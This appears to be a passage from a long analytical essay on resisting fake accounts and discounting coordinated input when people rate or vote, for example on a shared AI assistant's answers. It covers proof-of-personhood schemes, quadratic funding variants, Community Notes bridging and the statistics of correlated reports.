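where a and b are the vote counts. With c = 0.1, a result of 6,000 to 4,000 gives the leader a 54% chance, and certainty requires 148 times as many votes as the other side. More voters don't help, since only the ratio matters. For that value of c, if between a third and two thirds of people favour each option, the rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in a large electorate.

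### Fake names in schemes with payments

Payment rules don't necessarily deter extra accounts either. Under the VCG mechanism, Ann and Ben got the change they wanted for free by both overstating its value. With a second account, Ann could make both claims herself.

Auctions have the same weakness when bidders can bid on combinations of items. An auction is false-name-proof if no bidder can gain by bidding under several names. Guo and Conitzer (2012), in *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal*, cite a proof that, under mild conditions, such an auction of m items can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the best achievable value, or about 18% for ten items.

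Results are better when people share the cost of a service that can exclude anyone who doesn't pay. The Shapley mechanism charges an equal share to everyone who is willing to pay one. Suppose the service costs $100 and is worth $90 to Ann and $40 to Ben. Ben won't pay $50 and Ann won't pay $100, so neither gets the service. If Ann signs up twice, the cost is split into three shares of $33.33. Ann pays two of them, $66.67 in total, and Ben pays the third, so both get the service for less than it is worth to them.

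Mazorra (2024), in *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods*, proves that fake accounts don't worsen this mechanism's worst case. He measures performance by social cost, which is the money spent plus the value that excluded people miss. With n people, the mechanism's social cost is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the lowest achievable, or about 5.2 times for 100 people. This holds with or without fake accounts, provided nobody uses a strategy that another would always match or beat. Mechanisms under which nobody ever gains from a fake account have a worst case of more than (n + 1)/2 times the lowest achievable, or over 50 times for 100 people, if they cover their costs and meet some technical conditions.

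Ann's fake account did no harm because it paid a full share. But an extra account that rates a chatbot's answers pays nothing, and it helps set behaviour that also applies to people who would rather be excluded.

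## Proof of personhood and what it leaves open

Creating an extra account to rate a chatbot's answers costs almost nothing, so a developer who wants to cap each person's influence has to check that a different person is behind each account. This check is called proof of personhood. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) splits it into two conditions, that no two people share an identifier and that no person has more than one. Phone numbers fail the second condition because anybody can buy several.

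The check should also not reveal who the person is, because people who fear being identified may not report what they think.

### Counting people without identifying them

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how a service can do this. An issuer, such as a government or a company, keeps a list of public keys, which are long numbers. Each has a matching secret key that only its owner holds. When Ann enrols, the issuer checks that she hasn't enrolled before and lets her add one public key to the list.

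When Ann signs up to rate the shared assistant's answers, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she holds the secret partner of some key on the list and reveals nothing else. The phone also computes a code from her secret and the service's name. If Ann opens a second account with the same credential, the code is the same, so the developer can refuse the account or count both as one person. Her code is different at any other service, so companies can't use it to match their records, even with the issuer's help.

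The same anonymity makes a dishonest issuer hard to catch. If it adds 500 invented keys to its list, the developer sees 500 more valid proofs and can't pick them out. Adler and colleagues suggest outside audits. They also want credentials to expire, or issuers to recheck holders regularly, so that a stolen or sold credential eventually stops working.

The cap then depends on how the issuer finds out that Ann hasn't enrolled before.

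### Documents, irises and fingerprints

An issuer can rely on documents that a state has already checked. The issuer records that Ann's passport number has been used, but not which key she added. Some passports and identity cards carry a signed chip that software can verify. Photos of documents are much weaker evidence, since AI tools can fake them and criminals can buy pictures of real people holding their passports.

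The developer also has to trust every office that issues the documents. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, points out that a fraudster may need to fool or bribe only one official, perhaps starting with a name from a gravestone. Documents that support one identity also don't show that the person has no other. Some people can get two credentials without fraud because they have passports from two countries. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to an estimate that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may struggle to get one.

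Biometric systems measure the body instead. India's Aadhaar programme has enrolled over a billion people by their irises and fingerprints. To catch duplicate enrolments, it has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. Ford uses a false-match rate of one in 100,000 for an iris. That rate is fine for unlocking a phone, which takes one comparison, but with a billion people enrolled, it would produce about 10,000 false matches for each newcomer.

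Aadhaar therefore records two irises and ten fingerprints, and flags a duplicate only if enough of them match. Requiring both irises to match would cut the expected number of false matches from 10,000 to 0.1, if their errors were independent. This stricter test would protect honest newcomers but make it easier to enrol twice, because a cheat would need to disguise only one eye. Hackers have already fooled scanners with patterned contact lenses.

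The developer has to trust the scanners and their operators, since a corrupt operator can use computer-generated irises to enrol people who don't exist. Manual workers whose fingerprints have worn off, and people who have lost hands or eyes, may be unable to enrol. The issuer also needs a searchable record of everybody's biometrics, and nobody can replace a stolen iris pattern.

### Everyone in one place at the same time

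Ford prefers pseudonym parties, which he and a colleague proposed in 2008. The parties rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once.

1. People gather in an enclosed space, and the organizers close the entrances at a fixed time.
2. Attendees leave one by one. Each shows a code at the exit, and an organizer scans it.
3. The organizers publish the list of codes. Anyone who watched or filmed the exit can compare its length with the number of people who left.
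4. Each code works as one anonymous token until the next party.

Nobody shows identification, and attendees may wear masks. Parties in different towns must close their doors at the same moment, or people could travel from one to the next. Noon in one place is 3 a.m. in another, so Ford suggests changing the hour each time or dividing the world into three zones. With zones, determined people near a boundary could collect two tokens.

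Corrupt organizers might invent a party and fake the video of it. To deter them, Ford proposes a lottery that secretly sends volunteers to watch parties elsewhere. People who are in prison, at work or unable to travel get no token until they can attend.

Tokens from different parties can't be linked. If parties take place monthly and a developer collects ratings for training data over a year, someone who attends every party can count as twelve people. The developer can cap each person's influence within a month, but not over the whole year.

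### Vouching by friends and strangers

Other systems ask members to vouch for people they know. Ford objects that friends can confirm what they have seen but not what somebody hides. Ann's colleagues can confirm that she plays the piano if they have heard her, but not that she has no second account. If her choir knows her by another name, she can get each group to vouch for a different account.

Software can search the network for clusters of accounts that are closely connected to each other but have few outside links. A careful cheat avoids detection by linking each fake account to different real people. The software may also mistake honest people with few connections for fakes, and this method requires everyone to disclose whom they know.

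BrightID combines connections of this kind with online verification parties. Members choose which party to attend, so one person can attend one party under one name and a later party under another. Douceur described this timing problem for computer networks.

Some systems instead put members into small groups that all meet at the same time and confirm each other. A cheat can hire people to attend for his fake members, but Ford shows that he needs fewer people than he has fakes. Suppose the system pairs members at random and, because real people miss appointments, asks them to attend only half their meetings. If the cheat starts with 10% of all members, both members are his own in a tenth of his meetings, and he can report that those meetings took place without sending anybody. He needs hired people at only another 40% of his meetings to reach the required half.

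Many of these systems pay members an income or plan to, which would let him pay each hired person what one member earns and still take in 2.5 times what he spends. He can spend the profit on more fakes, which then meet each other more often. The table shows how many people he must hire for each round when there are 10,000 honest members and he attends no more meetings than the rule requires.

| Fake share of members | Fake members | Hired people, groups of two | Hired people, groups of four |
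|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,111 | 444 | 554 |
| 33% | 5,000 | 833 | 2,315 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 0 | 3,750 |
| 80% | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |

With pairs, the cheat no longer needs to hire anyone once half the members are fake. With groups of four, he reaches that point when about 80% are fake, and he needs far more people to get there. Larger groups slow the takeover but don't stop it, and Ford expects such systems to fall eventually unless honest membership keeps growing faster than the number of fakes. His argument is weaker where membership earns nothing, as is probably the case for rating a shared assistant, because the cheat would have to pay for each new fake himself. Pseudonym parties don't assign anyone to a group, so each hired attendee brings in only one token.

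Ford also compared the methods against four goals.

| Method | Open to nearly everyone | Equal influence | Secure | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Biometrics | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Vouching by friends | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| Tests by other members, such as group meetings | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Pseudonym parties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

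He calls the comparison informal, rates what each method could achieve if well designed, and gives full marks only to his own proposal. The "yes" for openness seems generous, since many people can't attend an event at a fixed hour. The table also leaves out the practical advantage that one biometric system already covers over a billion people.

### When a developer accepts several issuers

Adler and colleagues don't choose between these methods. They propose that each issuer give a person at most one credential and that there be several issuers, so that nobody depends on a single institution. Having several issuers weakens the cap, because a service that accepts three of them lets one person open up to three accounts.

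Suppose the shared assistant has 10,000 reporters and accepts credentials from three issuers. Everyone gets one credential except 500 organized supporters, who get all three. The supporters hold 1,500 of the 11,000 accounts, so their share rises from 5% to 13.6%. If they all report 1 and everyone else averages 0, the result is 0.136 instead of 0.05. The most one person can move the average roughly triples, to almost 0.0006. Eight people could also count as 24 users, more than the strongest certificate in the table from Xie and colleagues covers at ε = 0.1.

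Some sites may also want to let people keep separate accounts for different purposes. If a site allows three accounts per credential and accepts credentials from three issuers, one person can have nine accounts. That is still a limit, whereas a person who buys phone verifications can have as many accounts as she will pay for.

A developer can reduce the overlap by accepting issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check privately whether someone has already used that card with another issuer. But some people may have chosen one issuer to avoid dealing with another.

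### Who has a credential in 2026

One of the largest proof-of-personhood systems is World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. Its orb-shaped device photographs people's irises. Adler and colleagues note that World reported 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. The Block's *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026) reports that the company now claims more than 18 million people, about 0.2% of the world's population, hold its "Proof of Human". The figure was already nearly 18 million in March 2026, so growth seems to have slowed. These are the company's own numbers.

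Other systems were tiny when Adler and colleagues wrote. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022 and Idena several thousand. The government of British Columbia was issuing a similar credential, and the European Union was developing a digital identity wallet meant to reveal as little as possible about its holder. Several governments had restricted World's collection of data, and some had later lifted the restrictions. (Two of the paper's three lead authors worked at OpenAI, but the paper says that it doesn't endorse World or any other system.)

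World's recent products mostly confirm that a real person is present. In October 2026 it announced tools for banks and financial firms, including a check for participants in Zoom calls, though Biometric Update's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* notes that no bank is among the named partners. Biometric Update's *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* describes software World has released that lets people prove a claim from an identity document on their phone, such as being old enough to enter a bar, without sending the document to anyone.

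None of these products limits how often a person can rate or vote. X's Community Notes, where volunteers rate each other's notes on posts, comes closer because it has required each contributor to have a unique phone number. However, a phone verification for X costs only about 10 cents.

Requiring a credential can strengthen an organized group if few other people have one. Suppose a million people use the shared assistant and 500 of them organize. They can move the average by at most 0.001. If the developer then counts only verified users, all 500 organizers get credentials, but only 1% of the other users do. The pool shrinks to about 10,500, and the same 500 people can move the average by up to 0.095. A personhood check protects a model best when ordinary users already have credentials.

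### Rented credentials and hired hands

Even if no one could ever get a second credential, some people would let others use theirs. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them over to software, if a service lets people use a credential without limit. Similarly, bots can already get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep them out, by sending them to human workers who solve them for a fraction of a cent. Limiting the number of accounts per credential makes verified accounts scarcer and should raise their price.

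But the privacy of these credentials also makes them cheaper to rent. Ann's code is different at every service, so if she lends out her account on the shared assistant and the developer bans it, she keeps her accounts everywhere else. If she never rates answers, she gives up almost nothing by lending it. Suppose a rented account costs $5, fifty times the price of a fake one. Moving the average from 0 to 0.1 among 10,000 honest reporters then costs $5,560 instead of $111. That would deter most individuals, but not a company with millions at stake.

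Regular rechecks work against theft and outright sale because the original owner has to show up, but they do little about rental because an owner who is being paid will do so.

A system can make credentials more expensive to rent by paying their holders. In September 2020 Idena paid members the equivalent of $50 to $60 a month, according to Siddarth and colleagues, and few members would sell their place for less than it earned them. However, this kind of income also lets the cheat in Ford's example pay for more fake members.

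Ford has a partial answer to both bribery and threats. At a pseudonym party, each attendee would leave her phone at a desk and enter a curtained booth, where a machine prints one real token and several fake ones. Only she knows which is real. She can sell a fake token to a vote buyer, who can't tell the difference, and use the real one herself. The number of fakes would have to vary, or a buyer could demand the full set.

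Someone whose partner waits outside the booth may not be able to keep a real token safely. Ford suggests letting such people use the real token in the booth to hand their votes to someone they trust, then leave with only a fake. The machine was still a work in progress in 2020. The method also does little to stop willing sellers, who can tell the buyer which token is real, though the buyer has to take their word for it.

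### AI agents and organized people

A verified person can also let software act for her. World's product for AI agents lets people pass their proofs to an agent to present to other services. A developer can use the codes to recognize several agents that belong to one person and count them as one, as Adler and colleagues suggest. This protects the cap only if the cap covers everything the person contributes, because an agent can rate answers all day. A rule that only humans may rate is harder to enforce, since a person can sign up herself and later hand the account to an agent. One sign of this is an account that is active at all hours.

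Agents may also make people's ratings more alike. If thousands of verified users let the same AI model rate answers for them, their ratings will probably agree far more than they otherwise would, even if the users never coordinate. Each user is a real person with one account, so all of them would pass a personhood check.

The same is true of people who organize. When an online poll asked the public to name a new flavour of Mountain Dew, offensive suggestions rose to the top, and the poll's organizers had to take it down. A credential check would have changed nothing if each participant had voted only once. Ford doesn't count hiring people as a successful Sybil attack when the cheat needs one person for every identity, but treats it as coercion if the hired people vote as told.

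## Algorithms that discount coordinated input

A personhood check accepts 500 real people even if they act together. To make such a group count for less, a developer needs a correlation discount, a rule that gives less combined weight to reporters who are linked or usually agree. Gitcoin has used one such rule for years to divide grants, and X has used another, called bridging, to choose which corrections to show under posts.

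### A discount for each pair of donors

Under plain quadratic funding, a project's subsidy is a sum over pairs of donors. A pair of donors who give *a* and *b* adds 2√(*ab*). Four people who give $1 each form six pairs that add $2 each, so the subsidy is $12.

Buterin later suggested in *Pairwise coordination subsidies* that a pair should add less the more its two members support the same projects. The rule multiplies each pair's subsidy by

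M/(M + T).

The organizers calculate T by multiplying the two donors' gifts to each project, taking the square root of each product, and adding the results across all projects. M is an amount the organizers choose.

If M = $10, two strangers who each give $1 to the same project, and share no others, have T = 1 and earn it $1.82 in matching funds instead of $2. The discount is much steeper for large shared gifts. If two people each put $10,000 into a sham project that returns their money, plain quadratic funding adds $20,000, but the discounted rule adds $19.98. No pair can draw more than 2M, so k people can draw at most k(k − 1)M, however much they give.

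This limit still grows with the square of the group's size. With M = $10, it is $20 for two people, $900 for ten and $99,000 for a hundred. The discount barely reduces the subsidy for small gifts. If a hundred accounts each give $1 to one project, the project earns $9,000, compared with $9,900 under the plain rule. Buterin also suggested a lower M for donors whose identity is less certain. That would reduce the subsidy that fake accounts could earn, but it would not affect a hundred real people with verified identities.

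One reader of the post pointed out that people who care about climate change may give to the same projects without ever having met, and the rule discounts them as if they had coordinated. Buterin agreed that the rule disadvantages people with strong shared preferences, but thought that close-knit groups need the subsidy less because they already have ways to cooperate. Another reader pointed out that two partners could each persuade the public to back a different sham project. The partners never give to the same project, so the discount doesn't apply to them. Buterin doubted that any funding rule could prevent this, because a project that has tricked people into supporting it looks just like one that benefits them.

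### Counting support from both sides of a divide

*Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023) adopts a definition of collusion resistance that pairwise discounting fails. It also argues that cheating is only part of the problem, because ordinary friendship disrupts plain quadratic funding too.

Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, prove that projects receive too much funding when their donors also value each other's benefits. Donors stop giving when the benefits they count from the last dollar of funding add up to $1. Suppose Ann and Ben benefit equally from a project, and each values a dollar of benefit to the other at 50 cents. Each then counts 1.5 times their own benefit. They stop giving when the last dollar produces only 67 cents of actual benefit, so the project receives too much. When the subsidy pool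 is fixed, the excess comes out of other projects. In one of the paper's examples, a project that benefits a single person with enough generous friends takes nearly the whole pool from a project that benefits two people.

Their alternative, connection-oriented quadratic funding, works on groups of donors instead of individual pairs.

1. The organizers sort donors into groups. A donor can belong to several groups, with weights that add up to 1.
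2. For each pair of groups, the program finds the project's donors who belong to one group but not the other.
3. It adds up the gifts on each side, multiplying each gift by the donor's weight in that group.
4. It multiplies the two sums, takes the square root and adds the result to the subsidy. It counts every pair of groups twice, once in each order.

Donors who belong to both groups drop out of the calculation for that pair. The table shows the subsidy for four people who give $1 each, if everyone belongs to a single group.

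| Four donors who give $1 each | Plain quadratic funding | Connection-oriented |
|---|---|---|
| All in one group | $12 | $0 |
| Three in one group, one in another | $12 | $3.46 |
| Two groups of two | $12 | $4 |
| Four separate groups | $12 | $12 |

When nobody belongs to more than one group, the rule in effect treats each group as one donor. If 100 friends give $1 each and one outsider also gives $1, the subsidy is 2 × √100 = $20, while the plain rule would add $10,100. With 200 friends, the subsidy rises only to $28. Gitcoin then scales the subsidies to add up to the round's pool, usually between $50,000 and $200,000.

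### What Gitcoin used as groups

The discount depends on how the organizers define the groups. Gitcoin knew little about its donors, and only about 20% of them had published blockchain records of the events they had attended or the organizations they had joined. The designers therefore treated each project's donors as a group, weighting each donor's membership by the share of her donations that went to that project.

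This choice strongly affects whose donations count toward a project's subsidy. All of project X's donors belong to X's group, so no pair that includes this group adds to X's subsidy. The subsidy comes entirely from pairs of the other groups its donors belong to, and a person who gives only to X adds nothing to it.

Suppose Ann gives $1 each to X and Y, while Ben gives $1 each to X and Z. Ann has half her weight in Y's group and Ben has half his in Z's, so 50 cents of each gift to X counts. X's subsidy is $1, compared with $2 under the plain rule. If Ben instead gives to X and Y, as Ann does, X's subsidy is zero, even if the two have never heard of each other. One of the people who ran Gitcoin's funding rounds complained that when several donors follow projects closely and independently reach the same conclusion, they "start getting penalized".

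The weights make it costly to fake independence. An account that puts 90% of its money into X has only 10% of its weight in other groups, so at most 10% of its gift to X counts. Gitcoin had earlier tried sorting donors by the exact set of projects they supported, but the designers dropped that scheme because colluding accounts could appear unrelated just by adding small gifts to different projects.

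They also gave up their first formula, which had a stronger guarantee. If all members of a group gave more, the subsidy grew at most with the square root of the increase. To do this, the program took an extra square root of a donor's gift whenever she was linked to the other group. Nearly everyone at Gitcoin was linked to everyone else, so almost every gift got the extra root and the projects received nearly equal subsidies. Staff and grant recipients worried that the results no longer showed which projects were good. The formula now in use spreads the money less evenly but lacks that guarantee.

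### Thirty-eight funding rounds

Gitcoin introduced the rule in late 2023 and let the managers of each round choose between it, plain quadratic funding and a blend of the two. Over about a year and a half, managers chose the new rule or the blend in 32 of 38 rounds. Those 32 rounds gave out about $4 million of the roughly $4.5 million total. Miller and colleagues report that 89% of rounds used it, but 32 out of 38 is 84%. The 89% appears to be the share of the money.

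They also interviewed eight round managers who didn't work for Gitcoin. Six thought the plain rule favoured popular or well-marketed projects, and several called it a "popularity contest". All eight thought the new rule divided money better, and one said it had helped his round discourage attempts to game the system. But half worried that the new rule gave people less reason to take part, because a small gift no longer reliably attracted a large subsidy.

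The interviews can't show how much fraud the new rule prevented, because they record the opinions of a few people who knew the platform well, and Gitcoin also used other tools against fake accounts. One of the paper's authors worked part-time at Gitcoin when the current formula was designed, and Weyl co-invented quadratic funding.

The paper's simulations are narrower, with 25 donors in five equal groups giving to one project with no limit on the subsidy. Miller and colleagues varied how much donors cared about one another and how far that concern stayed within groups. The new rule led to at least as much total welfare as plain quadratic funding in every setting, and the plain rule came close to the best possible result only when donors cared little about one another. But none of the simulated donors cheated, and the program was given the groups, whereas Gitcoin has to guess them from donations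 that a campaign can plan.

### How Community Notes recognizes agreement across sides

Community Notes correct or add context to misleading posts on X. Meta has the same kind of feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to its *Community Notes* page (updated September 2026). X originally showed a note if at least 84% of its raters called it helpful, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). One political camp could reach that share if the other stayed away. In February 2022 X switched to bridging, which rewards support from people who usually disagree, rather than total support.

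The program doesn't know anyone's politics, so it works out viewpoints from how people have rated notes in the past. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the model. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and the program predicts the rating that person u will give to note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

μ is a constant for the whole site, about 0.17 in recent data. i_u is high if the person rates generously, and i_n is high if the note gets better ratings than the rest of the formula can explain. The viewpoints of the person and the note are f_u and f_n. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The program chooses the numbers that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty on large values. X can show a note only if i_n is above 0.40.

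If the raters' own numbers stay fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a line through points on a graph, with each rater's viewpoint on the horizontal axis and her rating on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is the note's viewpoint, and its height at the centre, after subtracting the average, is the note's score. A crowd of raters on one side mostly tilts the line, so a note usually needs good ratings from both sides to raise its score.

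The table applies the formula to raters at +0.5 and −0.5 who are neither generous nor harsh. It uses the penalties reported in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which are 0.15 for the note's score and 0.03 for its viewpoint. X scales these penalties differently, so its scores would differ somewhat.

| Who rates the note | Share who say "helpful" | Note's score |
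|---|---|---|
| 50 people on each side say helpful | 100% | 0.72 |
| 1,000 on one side say helpful, and nobody else rates it | 100% | 0.35 |
| 1,000 on one side say helpful, and 100 on the other side say unhelpful | 91% | 0.32 |
| 50 on each side say helpful, and 300 more on one side say unhelpful | 25% | 0.26 |

Only the first note scores above 0.40, although the old rule would have shown the first three. In the second row, either a good note or a partisan one could explain the ratings. The program attributes more of the support to viewpoint because the penalty on the score is five times the penalty on the viewpoint. With this formula, a million people on the same side would produce the same 0.35 as a thousand.

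The protection is weaker against a group closer to the centre. If everyone who rates the note is at 0.3 instead of 0.5, unanimous support gives it a score of 0.52. Truong and colleagues describe a second condition, that the note's viewpoint must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. This condition would still block the note, whose viewpoint would be 0.78.

The last row shows that one side can block a note much more easily than promote one, because a note needs support from both sides. Bridging therefore leaves many notes unresolved. By January 2025, X had marked 7.9% of its 1.85 million notes as helpful, and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, conclude from 1.9 million notes that divisive posts are the most likely to go uncorrected.

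Raters may also have changed their behaviour after the switch to bridging. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after it. Contributors' estimated viewpoints became less polarized, and their ratings split less clearly into two opposing groups. But the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. Other changes on the platform could have caused these shifts, although the pattern was similar among people who took part in both periods. Independent evaluators gave the later notes higher marks on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

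### Tests against organized raters

People organize to influence these ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note unhelpful. The note had earned the "helpful" label within about three hours, and it lost the label about a day later. The appeal may have caused this, but other raters could also have changed the result. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found at least twenty more such appeals by this channel and another.

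Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were helpful and which raters were dishonest. Each simulation had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. When 12% of the raters always marked down notes that they recognized as helpful, the program no longer showed any helpful notes, even though these raters didn't coordinate. A group that attacked only notes from one side needed about 20% of the raters to suppress almost all the helpful notes on that side, and it didn't affect the other side. When honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side, 5% could be enough.

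X has a filter that removes people whose ratings too often differ from the final verdicts. It worked while dishonest raters were few. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they were shifting the verdicts, so the filter no longer removed them.

By June 2025, about 1.15 million people had rated notes on X, so a campaign making up 5% of all raters would need roughly 58,000 people. But the average simulated note had only 92 ratings, and 5% to 20% of those is between 5 and 18 ratings. A campaign targeting one note can therefore use far fewer people than one targeting the whole system.

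Selvam and colleagues studied that smaller task with X's real data from January 2025. They calculated how many extra ratings would lift a recent note above 0.40 if the raters appeared to hold suitably different views. Fewer than ten would have lifted up to 10.7% of the notes that scored below the median and already had at least ten ratings. The figure was 7.0% if the raters' viewpoints were limited to the range that coordinated accounts reached in a simulation. So few ratings could not have lifted any note that X would have classed as unhelpful. The researchers estimated the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for phone plans to keep ten accounts eligible.

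A campaign can manipulate bridging because the algorithm infers a person's viewpoint from past ratings, and the campaign chooses how its accounts rate. If accounts with different rating histories all support the same note, the program counts that as agreement between opponents. Ten fake accounts that seem to disagree can then outweigh a thousand sincere people on one side, whereas under majority rule they would count as only ten people. Gitcoin's rule has a similar weakness, though a campaign there has to spend money on other projects to make its accounts look diverse.

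Selvam and colleagues also found that rating a note unhelpful can give it a higher score than not rating it at all. This can happen when the existing raters are all on one side and a low rating from someone further out on the same side tilts the fitted line so that its centre rises.

### What X changed

The study tested only the core of the system, not X's other safeguards. X looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike and rechecks scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, which adds little protection against accounts that already appear on both sides. Detecting similar accounts is more useful when a campaign reuses accounts across many notes. A note that X shows prominently also attracts more ratings from ordinary contributors, who may vote it back down.

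After the study, X added a check that limits a campaign's ability to choose its target. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications or a feed of notes that need help. It now recalculates each note's score from these ratings alone, and it doesn't show the note if the new score differs too much from the original. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, a campaign would need a hundred times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into the sample. In the paper's cost model, this would raise the price per note from about $30 to $3,000.

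If all contributors answer X's requests for ratings equally often, a campaign with 1% of the contributors supplies about 1% of the requested ratings on any note, however much it cares about that note. Its members may well answer more often than others, which would raise their share. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and X introduced the check before they published the results.

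### Applying these rules to AI behaviour

*A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (Miller, Kanich and Weyl, 2024) proposes connection-oriented funding as a general framework for public decisions, including how AI systems should behave. The 2025 paper adapts it to quadratic voting by setting a group's votes to the square root of what the funding rule would have given its project. If 500 people each spend one credit on a proposal, they cast 500 votes when the rule treats them as unrelated, but about 22 when it puts them all in one group.

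In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used a simple form of bridging to score proposed rules for a chatbot. The software grouped participants by how they had voted, then scored each proposal by multiplying together the shares of each group that agreed with it. A proposal with 60% support in each of two groups scores 0.36, while one with 90% support in one group and 20% in the other scores 0.18.

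Researchers have also trained a model on millions of Community Notes ratings and used it to choose AI-written notes that people with different views were likely to accept. In an experiment with 100 posts, participants preferred the chosen notes to the best existing ones about three quarters of the time. If a campaign had distorted the ratings, a model trained on them could repeat the distortion.

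These methods work on a shared list of notes or proposals because many people rate the same items. Community Notes counts a rating only if the note has at least five ratings and the rater has rated at least ten notes. The methods are harder to apply to chatbot ratings because an answer in a private conversation usually has one reader, so a thumbs-up on it shows little about whom that person usually agrees with.

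## Whether coordinated input should count for less

Gitcoin and X both give less combined weight to people who usually agree. Whether a developer should do the same depends partly on what the reports are for. If a rater marks an answer as false, her report is evidence about a fact, and coordination with other raters weakens that evidence. But if she asks for shorter answers, she is saying what she wants, and her preference is just as real if she coordinated with others.

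### When reports are evidence

The argument for discounting evidence has four steps.

1. Each report is a clue to a question that has a correct answer.
2. Clues from many people are valuable because their separate mistakes tend to cancel out.
3. People who coordinate, or rely on the same sources, tend to make the same mistakes.
4. Their reports therefore tell the developer less than the same number of independent reports, and should have less weight.

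The mathematics behind this starts with the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose people choose between two answers, each person has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If each person is right 55% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right 63% of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 is right 99.9% of the time.

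People rarely err independently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), even a secret ballot doesn't make votes independent, because voters share evidence, concepts and circumstances. If everyone has read the same misleading article, they will make the same mistake even if they have never met.

Statisticians measure the loss with an effective number, which is how many independent reports would be as informative as the correlated ones. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard derivation. Let each of n reports have variance v, and let any two have correlation ρ. Their sum then has variance nv + n(n − 1)ρv, so their average has variance

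v × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

The average of m independent reports has variance v/m. The two are equal when

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 reports and a correlation of 0.1, m is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. A million reports with the same correlation also carry about as much information as 10 independent ones, because m can never exceed 1/ρ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong.

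Correlation also makes lopsided results more common. If the evidence is evenly balanced, at least nine of twelve independent observations will favour a given side 7.3% of the time. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) calculates that this rises to 17.3% when the correlation is 0.1.

### How far the evidence argument goes

The effective number describes the error of an average, and a majority vote can do much better or no better with the same correlation. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers voters who sometimes all copy one common answer and otherwise judge independently. If 1,001 such voters are each right 55% of the time and copy the common answer on a tenth of the questions, the correlation between any two of them is 0.1, but their majority is right about 95% of the time.

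Now suppose they never copy each other, but some questions mislead everybody. Each person's chance of being right varies from question to question around 55%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The correlation is again about 0.1, but the majority is right only about 62% of the time, roughly as often as a majority of 11 independent people would be. A developer who knows only the correlation can't tell which of these cases applies.

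Even when reports are correlated, the extra ones do no harm. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove that, under assumptions more realistic than Condorcet's, large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. This result supports giving correlated reports a small weight rather than ignoring them. Pivato's *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017) shows that a large group can converge on the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. People who each influence only a few friends could meet this condition, but followers of one campaign would not.

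The same formula gives a reason to value agreement between opponents. If two reporters' errors have a correlation of −0.5, the errors tend to offset each other, so m is 4 and the pair is worth four independent reporters. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes a similar 1992 result by Krishna Ladha, which found that negative dependence between groups can make a majority more accurate even when some voters are poorly informed.

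A more practical objection is that people also agree because they are right. If 1,000 raters all mark a false statement as false, their reports match perfectly and none of them is wrong. The argument for discounting concerns shared errors, which a developer can measure only on questions with known answers, as Kohli did. A rule based only on how often people agree will also discount the best-informed raters, as one of Gitcoin's round managers complained.

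### When reports are claims

Suppose 500 blind users all ask the assistant to describe images in more detail. All 500 would benefit from the change, whether or not they know each other or have organized. If the developer wants to know what people want, each person's interest counts in full. Because their reports are perfectly correlated, their effective number is 1, and weighting them by that number would let two sighted users who find the descriptions slightly tedious outweigh them.

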